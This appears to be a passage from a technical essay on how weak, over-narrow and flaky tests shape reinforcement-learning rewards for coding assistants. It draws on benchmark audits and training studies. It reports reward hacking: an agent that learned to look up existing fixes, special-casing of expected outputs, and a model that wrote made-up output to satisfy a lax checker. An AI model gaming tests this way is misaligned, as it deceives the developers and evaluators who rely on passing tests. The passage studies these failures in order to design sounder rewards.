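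The table also shows that passing the same tests is weaker evidence of correctness when the model is weaker. On the hardest problems, only 18% of the 7B model's programs that passed the TACO tests were right. This is partly because a weaker model writes more wrong programs, so more of them pass by mistake. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports generated tests that accept 91.4% of correct programs and reject 87.8% of wrong ones. With these tests, about 35% of passing programs are wrong if the model writes correct code 20% of the time, but only 3% are wrong if it does so 80% of the time. A training run that used them would therefore get its least reliable rewards at the start, when most of the assistant's programs are still wrong.

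*SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for tasks involving whole repositories, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Some of the new tests were at first too strict, and the researchers corrected them by hand in 53 tasks. With those tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 15% of the patches. Average scores also fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

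*UTBoost* (2025), an earlier attempt to add tests, found errors in 28.4% of the patches it checked for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 15.7% for SWE-bench Verified. These figures are easy to misread. The second, for example, is based on 584 patches, probably all from the few tasks whose tests *UTBoost* had strengthened. Only 105 of Yu and colleagues' 11,041 patches, about 1%, failed the same added tests.

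### Models trained on weaker and stronger tests

He and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using the same roughly 5,000 problems and the same settings. Both copies received an all-or-nothing reward, but one was scored by the TACO tests and the other by HardTests. The researchers then tested both models on 105 new problems.

| Training | Correct on first attempt | Solved within 10 attempts |
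|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

Training on the weaker tests slightly lowered the rate of correct first attempts, and training on the stronger tests slightly raised it. With only 105 problems, differences of one or two points could be chance. The gap of 8 problems in the number solved within 10 attempts is more convincing.

A second experiment shows how noisy these measurements can be. The researchers had the model imitate its own earlier programs. Its rate of correct first attempts fell to 36.0% when those programs had all passed HardTests, 34.0% when they had all failed, and 32.8% when they were a random mix. The mix did worse than the failed programs, which is hard to explain by test quality.

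Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *CodeContests+*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model once with the tests from CodeContests, a widely used set of competition problems, and once with improved tests for the same problems. The improved tests raised the rate of correct first attempts on new problems from 95.8% to 96.5% for easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% for medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% for hard ones.

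Neither comparison isolates the effect of coverage gaps, because the weaker tests also rejected correct code. On more than 4,000 problems, the old CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, often because the test inputs broke the problem's rules. TACO's tests rejected about a fifth of the 7B model's correct programs, while HardTests rejected 8%. Part of each gain may therefore come from no longer penalising correct code.

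*ATGen* (2025) trained coding models on rewards from different test-writing models. Scores kept rising with its own, stronger test writer but stayed low and flat with an earlier one, UTGen. These scores come from training, so they are weaker evidence than a test of the finished models.

All these models worked from complete problem descriptions. No one seems to have published the same comparison for assistants that talk to a simulated developer. Researchers could run it fairly simply by making two versions of ColBench, with every test of one kind, such as those for invalid input, removed from half of the tasks in one version and from all of them in the other. They would then train an assistant on each version and count its questions about that kind of requirement. If each question carried a small penalty, the calculations above predict that the first assistant would keep asking these questions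 and the second would stop.

### Code that passes but isn't wanted

Rewarding an assistant for passing tests can favour special-casing, where a program hard-codes the expected results for particular inputs instead of using a general method. Hidden tests make this difficult because the assistant never sees the expected results. Over thousands of tasks, it can still learn what the tests usually cover and put little care into what they don't. Agents that work in repositories have more ways to earn the reward without doing the task. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an agent that learned late in training to look up the existing fix. The team then blocked these lookups.

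Code that neglects untested cases is harder to notice. Yu and colleagues examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had incorrect logic, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow solutions. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways, and people also forget edge cases.

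Code that passes the tests can also change more than it should. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traces 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly wrong to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. An assistant could ask whether the developer wants such a change, but if the tests never run the affected code, asking earns no extra reward in training.

Project maintainers consider more than whether a patch passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a review of 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed them without knowing who had written each patch. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have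 rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and better tests could have caught those. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which unit tests don't measure. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality. So a model that passes more tests doesn't have to write worse code.

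METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. An assistant in conversation could ask about a project's conventions before writing code, but it would gain nothing by asking if its reward came only from tests.

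A correct program can still leave a developer without the help they asked for. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models programming tasks from simulated developers who wanted different kinds of explanation and presentation. Of 4,594 conversations that ended in passing code, 2,014 (43.8%) left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet. The rate was 22.3% for a detail-minded professional and 66.7% for someone who wanted plain language. In one conversation, the program was correct, but the assistant wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand. The researchers chose the tasks and users to bring out such differences, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

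In *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, Kim, Garg and colleagues argue that passing tests is the wrong criterion for programming assistance. In one real exchange they cite, the user only needed to hear that a network port was hard-coded and that no further setting was necessary, so there was no new program to test. Their benchmark contains 3,286 questions from software projects. A model extracts "satisfaction conditions", or statements of what would resolve the user's problem, from each original conversation. The same model then judges whether the assistant has met them.

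The objection is strongest when the user wants an explanation or help finding a bug. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, slightly more developers wanted AI to search for answers (77.9%) than to generate code (75.7%). When the assistant's job is to deliver a function, running the code is still the best check on whether it works. *CodeAssistBench* also requires solutions to work when run for the 238 questions that come with a working software environment, even if the explanation is good. Because a model produces both the conditions and the verdicts, training on them would bring back the risk of reward hacking that led DeepSeek to avoid such graders.

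### Ways to close the gaps

For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen team generated tests at scale without human checking. Its models wrote several candidate tests and several independent solutions for each task, and the team kept the tests on which most solutions agreed. This filters out tests with mistaken expected values, as long as the solutions don't share the mistake. Other steps removed ambiguous tasks and tests that didn't match their tasks.

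The same vote could remove necessary tests in tasks with hidden requirements. If the solutions are based only on the opening request for `shipping_cost`, about 20% of them will have a threshold of 50 euros, 60% will raise an error for unknown countries, and 90% will return 0 for an empty basket. A majority vote would keep the empty-basket test and drop the threshold tests, even though the assistant most needs to ask about the threshold. To avoid this, the solutions have to be based on the full requirements.

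Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to write both programs and tests. Their method, CURE, runs every generated program on every generated test and on a set of trusted tests. Programs earn more reward the more trusted tests they pass. If $W$ programs fail at least one trusted test, and $w_k$ of those pass the generated test $k$, then the reward for that test amounts to

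$$R_k = \begin{cases} W - w_k & \text{if every program that passes all trusted tests also passes test } k \\ -w_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A good test accepts all the right programs and rejects many wrong ones, so a test that accepts everything earns 0. After training on 4,500 problems, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models wrote correct code 5.3% more often. Using the trained model's tests as a reward for training other models also worked about as well as using trusted tests.

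CURE doesn't need a reference solution, but it doesn't fix gaps in the trusted tests. Suppose the trusted tests are the eight that remain for `shipping_cost`. Of ten generated programs, four pass all eight tests, but one of those four ships to unknown countries for free. The other six fail because they have the wrong threshold, though four of them handle unknown countries correctly. If the model now writes a test for unknown countries, that test rejects one of the four programs counted as correct and accepts four of the six counted as wrong. The model gets a reward of −4, so training would discourage it from writing the missing test.

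More generated tests wouldn't solve this either, as a theorem in the same paper helps to show. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is right, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The theorem assumes that right programs pass all right tests and fail all wrong ones. If $m$ independent tests score each program, a right program is almost certain to beat a wrong one for large $m$ exactly when

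$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00} > 0$$

and the chance that it does is at least about $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$. With $p_u = 0.8$, $p_{01} = 0.3$ and $p_{00} = 0.2$, $\mu$ is 0.52, and 100 tests give at least about 97%. But a program whose only fault lies in a gap passes every right test. For that program $p_{01}$ is 1, so $\mu$ can't be positive however many tests the model writes.

The assistant could also ask the developer to confirm tests. In TiCoder, a 2024 system that Kim and colleagues list among earlier work on conversational programming, the assistant proposes tests and the developer says whether they match the behavior he or she wants. For `shipping_cost`, the assistant might ask whether a basket sent to a country without a rate should raise an error. If the developer says yes, that settles the requirement and provides a test for it.

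In training, the trainer could add confirmed tests to the hidden ones. But the assistant would then influence its own grading. Under an all-or-nothing reward, each added test is another way to fail, so the assistant would do best to propose only tests it was sure to pass, or none. A separate model could propose the tests instead, but its tests might also omit unknown countries, and a simulated developer might confirm a wrong test.

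Some of these gaps need a score other than test results. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents clarify requirements with a client, scores the agent's answers to questions about the requirements separately from its code. In training, such a score could reward the assistant for knowing the requirement for unknown countries even if no test checks it. Masud and colleagues recommend that, where possible, learned judgments of qualities such as readability count only once the code passes its tests. That way, a well-presented program that doesn't work can't outscore one that does.

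For small functions with a reference solution, the most direct remedy seems to be mutants, which are copies of that solution with a deliberate error. For each hidden requirement of `shipping_cost`, a model would write a mutant that gets only that requirement wrong: one with a threshold of 60 euros, one that rounds down, one that charges nothing for unknown countries, and one that charges 5 euros for an empty basket. If a mutant passes every test, the suite has a gap. Closing it takes only an input for which the mutant and the reference solution return different results, because the reference solution's output is the expected result.

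This needn't be expensive. He and colleagues spent an average of $0.23 per problem to generate their tests. At that rate, tests for the 10,000 ColBench training tasks would cost about $2,300. But a person or model still has to think of each requirement before writing a mutant for it.

Adding tests generated from the reference solution also risks rejecting valid code. A test might send an empty basket to an unknown country and require the error that the reference solution happens to raise, although nobody chose that behaviour. The 53 suites that Yu and colleagues had to correct by hand contained tests like this, which rejected valid fixes for differing from the official one.

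## Tests that demand details the developer never gives

An over-narrow test rejects code that meets every stated requirement because the test insists on one unstated detail. Here is one for `shipping_cost`:

```python
def test_unknown_country_text():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError) as error:
        shipping_cost([20.00], "XX")
    assert str(error.value) == "unknown country"
```

The developer wants an error for a country without a rate. This test also requires the message to be exactly "unknown country". A function that raises "no shipping rate for XX" does what the developer wants but fails the test, and under the all-or-nothing reward the whole conversation scores 0.

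The effect on training depends on what the developer can answer. In ColBench, the simulated developer has the reference solution and can look up the message in it. An assistant that asks for the wording gets it, so the message is one more hidden requirement, and the test rewards asking about it.

A simulated user given only a description in words, like the one in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, may know that the function should raise an error but not what the error message should be. Other simulated users may know a detail but be told not to introduce names, code or numbers. In both cases, the assistant cannot find out what the test requires by asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call a question answerable only if the full version of the issue contains the missing information.

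Real developers can't always answer either. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) notes that people often can't state everything they expect until they see a result that gets something wrong.

The developer's answer can also conflict with the tests. If the developer asks for the message "country not served" but the tests expect a different one, an assistant that follows the instruction fails.

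### An error text that no question can reveal

Suppose the developer has no message to give, and the assistant guesses the text correctly with probability 0.05. Under the all-or-nothing reward, this multiplies every chance of passing by 0.05. An assistant that asks nothing passes with probability 0.054 × 0.05 = 0.0027, and one that asks about all four original requirements passes with probability 0.05. Asking the four questions therefore raises the probability of passing by about 0.047, but the earlier penalty of 0.05 per question subtracts 0.20 from the reward, so the best policy is to ask nothing.

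| Exact error text | Passes without questions | Passes after all useful questions | After costs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 0.054 | 1.00 | 0.80 | ask all four |
| Tested, developer can't supply it | 0.0027 | 0.05 | −0.15 | ask nothing |
| Tested, developer can supply it | 0.0027 | 1.00 | 0.75 | ask all five |

The developer still cares about the free-shipping threshold as much as before, but the assistant no longer gains enough by asking about it to offset the penalty. The extra test lowers the penalty at which asking stops being worthwhile from 0.282 per question to 0.0141.

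Removing the penalty makes the questions worth asking again, but GRPO's training signal would rarely reflect their value. With five rollouts per task, all five fail with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, even when the assistant is fully informed, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. In another 20% of groups, exactly one rollout passes, and training favours it over the other four, although it differs from them only in the wording of an error message.

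With the penalty, a group of five failures can teach the assistant not to ask questions. Suppose four of the conversations contain four questions each and get a reward of −0.20, while the fifth contains none and gets 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the conversation without questions has an advantage of +2 and the others have −0.5, just as if it had been the only one to pass. Subtracting the penalty only when the code passes, as suggested earlier, would avoid this because all five failures would get 0. The average reward for asking all four questions would then be 0.04, still well above 0.0027.

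Now let the developer know the text. Once the assistant has settled the other four requirements, asking for the wording raises its chance of passing from 0.05 to 1. That one question is worth 0.95, more than any question in the original task. (Asked first, it would gain only 0.051.)

A training task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, shows almost the same jump. According to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission should raise a particular error, but the hidden test also requires an exact message that the issue doesn't include. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at the task. After they added one sentence with the message, it passed seven out of eight.

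The fractional reward limits the damage if only the over-narrow test fails. With eleven tests for `shipping_cost`, an assistant that asks about the threshold, rounding and unknown countries still passes about 90% of them on average, so those three questions are still worth asking. But if the test file imports a helper function whose name nobody mentioned, and the assistant chose a different name, none of the tests can run and the fractional reward is 0 too.

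### How common over-narrow tests are

The import problem occurs in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original fix introduced but the issue description doesn't mention, so many valid solutions fail before any test runs.

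OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found 59.4% seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were over-narrow in the sense used here. In another 18.8%, they checked features that the description never requested. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two.

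An assistant in conversation could reasonably ask whether anything else was wrong with `nthroot_mod`, and a developer who knew about the whole change could answer, but the assistant has much less reason to ask what to name a helper function.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Over-narrow tests make problems hard to solve, so they should be more common among these problems than in the rest of the benchmark. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the rate for all 500 would be about 16%.

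*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated the rate for the whole set. Two language models read each issue and its tests and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. For 117 of the 500 problems (23%), both judged that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of those with overly specific tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though most of the labelled tasks were clear cases.

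They also had a model loosen the flagged tests and ran the loosened tests on 2,186 failed patches from leading agents, and 61% passed. Some of the passing patches may be wrong, since a looser test also accepts more bad code. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. It estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. An automated review classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 34.1%. These figures include tasks with overly strict tests or missing requirements, but also tasks whose tests are too weak, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

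The benchmark's maintainers, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they have since repaired or removed 480 tasks. The largest group had faults in the grading scripts or the software environment, but in 141 tasks the tests required something that the instructions didn't state. The best agent now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

Training tasks usually get less checking than benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from open-source Python projects. For every suspicious test, they had coding agents write a different fix that followed the issue, then ran the test on it. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, a test rejected such a fix. However, a model judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspicious details by hand and agreed in 33 cases that neither the issue nor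 the code settled the detail, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

### What such tests teach

Zhang and colleagues also followed these tasks through training with GRPO. In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the model had never solved before training, compared with 20% of those it had solved at least once in eight attempts. The flawed tasks it had never solved behaved much like the shipping example with the unknown error text. They made up 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the groups in which attempts received different rewards.

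The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved had more influence, accounting for 19.5% of the groups in which rewards differed. One of these tasks, from the data analysis library pandas, is to add a warning when someone uses a particular outdated input. The test requires the warning's exact text, which isn't in the issue. All eight attempts in one group added the warning. The two that passed used the original wording, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. Training therefore favoured the original wording, although other attempts had fixed the issue just as well.

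The study doesn't establish how the model produced the sentence in those two attempts. It may have remembered later pandas code or guessed the project's usual phrasing. A Django task provides clearer evidence of memory. GPT-5.2 had to add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require, and its written reasoning referred to the Django version that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

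These agents worked alone. No study seems to have trained a conversational assistant on over-narrow tests and then examined its questions, so what follows is inference. If one model writes all the training tasks, the error messages its tests require probably follow a few patterns. An assistant could learn these patterns from occasional lucky passes, which would raise its chance of guessing the text above 0.05. In the shipping example, asking about the threshold, rounding and unknown countries becomes worthwhile again once that chance exceeds about 0.18. The assistant would then have to learn the test writer's phrasing before it had a reason to ask about the free-shipping threshold. That phrasing would be useless with a developer who words errors differently.

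Over-narrow tests might also train an assistant to build more than anyone asked for. In another moto task, the issue asks for one function to return results in pages, but a test requires a second function to do so too. Of 40 training attempts, 30 failed only that test. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one to earn a reward. In conversation, the same reward could teach an assistant to add likely extras without checking whether the developer wants them.

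If the simulated developer can supply every tested detail and the tests often demand exact text, the assistant earns a large reward by asking how each message should be worded. A real developer who doesn't care about the wording would find those questions tiresome.

### When answers and tests disagree

A simulated developer's honest answer can contradict the tests, just as an invented one can. If the description makes shipping free "above 50 euros" but the tests also require free shipping at exactly 50, a developer who knows only the description will confirm "above 50". The assistant then fails the threshold tests, although it might have guessed `total >= 50` and passed if it hadn't asked.

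Dan and colleagues found 15 tasks in SWE-bench Pro whose instructions contradicted the tests. In one, the instructions specify that a function takes one type of object, but the test passes it another. They corrected the instructions in ten of these tasks. They discarded the other five because the tests were wrong and they had decided not to rewrite instructions to match wrong tests.

Refusing to answer can mislead the assistant too. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions outside programming, the simulated user replies "That is irrelevant" when its background information doesn't contain the answer. If a simulated developer gave that reply when asked about the error text, the assistant would conclude that the wording didn't matter, even though the reward depended on it. "I have no preference" would be an honest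 reply, but then the tests should accept any wording.

*SWE-Clar* checks for such disagreements by having a second model compare each of the simulated client's draft replies with the full requirements before the coding agent sees the reply. The client and the second model may use the tests to confirm a stated requirement, but they can't add a requirement based on a test alone. They must report any conflict between two authoritative sources instead of choosing a plausible answer.

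The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. According to *SWE-Clar*, 46.0% of those went from incorrect to correct after revision, and 2.9% from correct to incorrect. Most of the rest were already correct before revision, so some revisions concerned other faults, such as revealing too much. There are no figures for wrong replies that the second model approved on first reading.

### Filtering and repairing the tasks

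Training teams often drop tasks that a model never solves. In conversational training, this would remove some of the best tasks. An assistant that asks nothing fails all eight attempts at the original `shipping_cost` task 64% of the time because the task requires asking questions. A better filter is to give a solver everything the developer could tell it and check whether it passes.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses two such checks for coding and database tasks with missing details. Reference models must pass no more than 5% of the time without help, and at least one must come close to 90% when given all the missing details. The original `shipping_cost` task narrowly fails the first check, at 5.4%. With the unanswerable error text, it passes the first check but fails the second, because the chance of success is only 5% even with full information.

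The informed solver should receive what the developer can say but not the reference solution, because it could copy the message from that solution. Dan and colleagues had a person do a similar check on their repairs. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote the code from the revised instructions alone, and they accepted the revision only if that code passed.

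Even an informed solver can fail because the task is hard, or pass an over-narrow test through memory or a lucky guess. Failures due to difficulty become less common as solvers improve. If agents can solve 99.4% of repaired tasks, repeated failure by a strong, fully informed agent suggests that the task is faulty. Passes due to memory or luck are harder to address using pass rates alone. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the never-solved tasks in their sample with ones the model sometimes solved, training on the new sample gave no better average score across two benchmarks than training on the original. Training on the same number of individually audited tasks, matched for difficulty, raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. The audit had removed some tasks, repaired others and added replacements, so it's unclear which change helped most.

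Many over-narrow tests depend on a specific name, and task writers can prevent those by specifying the interface in advance. The request for `shipping_cost` already gives the function's name and arguments, but it should also give the error type if the tests accept only a `ValueError`. The original tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) list the names and signatures of new public functions and classes for this reason. Those lists didn't cover exact values or messages, which is partly why the later audits still found faults. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) also specifies which outputs must match, and tests programs only through their external interface, such as the command line.

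If the interface wasn't fixed in advance, a rough filter can still catch missing names. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes dropping tasks whose tests fail on invalid imports or references, because an agent would have to guess the names. This filter wouldn't catch the error text, because that requires checking what each test demands. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model to check whether the information available to the solver justifies every tested requirement. For conversational tasks, that information should include the answers the developer could give.

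Once a check has found an unstated detail, the task's maker can add it to the request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, checked 17,861 training tasks and rewrote 1,233 issues this way. Such additions can give away part of the solution. One of Zhang and colleagues' repairs named the function that the test called, which also told the agent where to make the fix. Only 184 of their 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks. In conversational training, the missing detail could go into the simulated developer's instructions instead, so that the assistant has to ask for it.

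The alternative is a test that accepts several behaviours. For the error text, it's enough to delete the last line of the test, so that it only requires the function to raise a `ValueError`. If the test accepted any type of error, a function that crashes because of a misspelled variable would pass too. Similarly, one of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests was meant to accept different ways of writing the path to Pylint, but it also accepted a wrong path such as `/tmp/pylint`.

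*SWE-Clar* guarded against both kinds of error by running every test suite on a second correct implementation, which had to pass, and on a deliberately wrong one, which had to fail. For `shipping_cost`, the second implementation could raise "no shipping rate for XX", which would expose the overly narrow test.

The right repair depends on what the developer uses the message for. If another program in the web shop searches for the exact text "unknown country", the wording is a real requirement, and the simulated developer should know it. If the message is only for people to read, the test should accept any wording.

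## Tests that give different results on the same code

Masud and colleagues describe rewards from compilers and tests as deterministic, and for `shipping_cost` they are. The function uses only its two arguments and a fixed table of rates, so its ten tests give the same result every time. Other tests are less predictable. A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, as this one might:

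```python
def test_large_basket_is_fast():
    start = time.perf_counter()
    shipping_cost([0.01] * 1_000_000, "FR")
    assert time.perf_counter() - start < 0.05
```

Adding up a million prices takes a few milliseconds on an idle machine, so the test normally passes. On a machine that is also running hundreds of other rollouts, the same function may take too long and fail the test.

### Causes and measured rates

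Time limits are a common cause of flaky tests, and *Taming Timeout Flakiness* (2024) examined them in almost a million test executions for SAP HANA, a large database system. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review, lists other causes, including random numbers, outside services, differences in hardware, and tests that share data and so depend on the order they run in. Concurrent code is another cause, because its parts can finish in a different order each time. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the test is flaky, since that also depends on the environment.

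Test suites for whole repositories often contain flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. Such tests are rare for short functions that use no clock, files or network. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) uses data from running the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, which revealed 810 flaky tests in 22 of the projects. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found flaky tests in 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, and in 30 of those the reference solution itself sometimes failed.

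More recent figures for stored patches are lower. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests six times for each of 1,929 archived results on SWE-bench Verified. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six reruns contradicted the archived verdict, though seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Of the 112 SWE-bench Pro patches in their main sample that the official evaluation had rejected, 9 passed every rerun, for reasons they didn't establish.

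Infrastructure failures can be much more common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that crashes, login errors, interrupted model services and similar faults ended about 27% of the original trials on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The analysis excluded those trials. At that rate, a training system that scored such failures as 0 would give the assistant no reward for more than a quarter of its rollouts, regardless of what it had asked or written.

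### What random failures do to the reward

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's code is right, $a$ the probability that right code fails anyway, and $b$ the probability that wrong code passes anyway. The expected all-or-nothing reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

A question that raises $p$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is therefore worth $(1-a-b)(p_1-p_0)$. If $a + b$ is below 1 and both rates are the same for all programs, noise shrinks every question's value by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

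Suppose each of the ten `shipping_cost` tests wrongly fails 2% of the time, independently of the others. Correct code then passes all ten with probability $0.98^{10}$, or 81.7%, so $a$ is 0.183. Wrong code still fails, so $b$ is 0. These false failures reduce the value of asking about the threshold first from 0.216 to 0.176, and the value of asking about rounding next from 0.27 to 0.22.

A penalty for asking doesn't shrink along with these values. Once the assistant knows the other three answers, the empty-basket question is worth 0.10 with reliable tests and 0.082 with flaky ones. It is still worth asking at the earlier penalty of 0.05, but wouldn't be if $a$ rose above 0.5. Under the fractional reward, each false failure removes only a tenth of a point, so question values fall by 2%, compared with 18% under the all-or-nothing reward.

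Flaky tests affect GRPO more strongly. If all five rollouts in a group contain correct code, reliable tests give them the same reward, and the group has no effect on training. With the flaky tests, 64% of such groups contain both passes and failures. For rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are +0.5 for each pass and −2 for the failure, even if the assistant asked the same questions and wrote the same function in all five rollouts. Switching to the fractional reward doesn't help here, because scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 produce the same advantages after scaling.

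Over many rollouts these errors should cancel, since each false failure is equally likely to hit any correct program. But they dilute the useful signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the average advantage of right code exceeds that of wrong code by

$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

where $q$ is the share of rollouts that pass. When half the code is right, the flaky tests reduce this difference from 2.0 to 1.66. When 90% is right, it falls from 3.33 to 1.85. By then 10% of rollouts fail because of a real mistake and 16% fail although the code is correct, so most of the failures that training discourages are false. The noise therefore does the most damage late in training, when the assistant has only rare mistakes left to learn from.

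### When the failures depend on the code

The calculation changes if some correct programs fail more often than others. Python's floating-point numbers can be off by a tiny fraction, which rounding up can turn into an extra cent. Suppose the assistant asks whether charges must be exact, the developer says yes, and the assistant uses Python's slower decimal arithmetic. Suppose also that the test suite has a time limit, which the decimal version exceeds on 30% of runs and the faster floating-point version on 2%.

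If a share $c$ of such tasks has a test that catches the extra cent, the quick version earns $0.98(1-c)$ on average and the exact version earns 0.70. Following the developer's answer therefore earns more only if $c$ is above about 0.29. Below that, training steers the assistant toward the quick version and away from asking the question that led it to the exact one. The same could happen with code that uses several threads, contacts a server or depends on the date.

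In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random checker errors from systematic ones, which depend on the task and the model's output. They trained small models on arithmetic and deliberately rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting equations. The models first stopped using that format and then learned the arithmetic, eventually doing about as well as with a reliable checker. The format doesn't matter in arithmetic, so the models lost nothing useful by avoiding it. In a programming conversation, similar errors might teach the assistant to avoid what the developer asked for.

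False passes were more harmful. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A flaky test can create a weak version of this incentive if it sometimes passes wrong code, for example because two threads happen to finish in the right order. However, the assistant can exploit this only by writing code that makes a false pass more likely.

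Time limits could bias training against asking the developer questions. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) notes that on Terminal-Bench 2, delays in the model service and repeated requests count toward the same time limit as the work itself. If a training system also counts the time the simulated developer takes to reply, each question makes the assistant more likely to run out of time. This hidden penalty for asking would be largest when the servers were busiest. Pausing the clock while the developer replies would remove it.

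### How much noise training tolerates

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| False-fail rate $a$ | False-pass rate $b$ | $1-a-b$ | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
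| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when 70% of its correct programs were marked as failing. As the theory predicts, it learned almost nothing when verdicts were no better than chance and got worse when they were slightly worse than chance. False failures did less harm than false passes at the same value of $1-a-b$, which is reassuring for flaky tests that mainly reject correct code. Rad and colleagues also predict that noise slows learning without changing the final accuracy, but two passes over the data were too few to check that.

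The pattern of the errors matters as well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each, using the share of tests passed as the reward. They reversed 10% of the test results in different ways:

| What they reversed together | Final score on new problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% |
| All results in a group of rollouts | 88.3% |
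| One test's results for the whole group | 88.1% |
| All results of one rollout | 86.3% |
| Each result separately | 85.2% |

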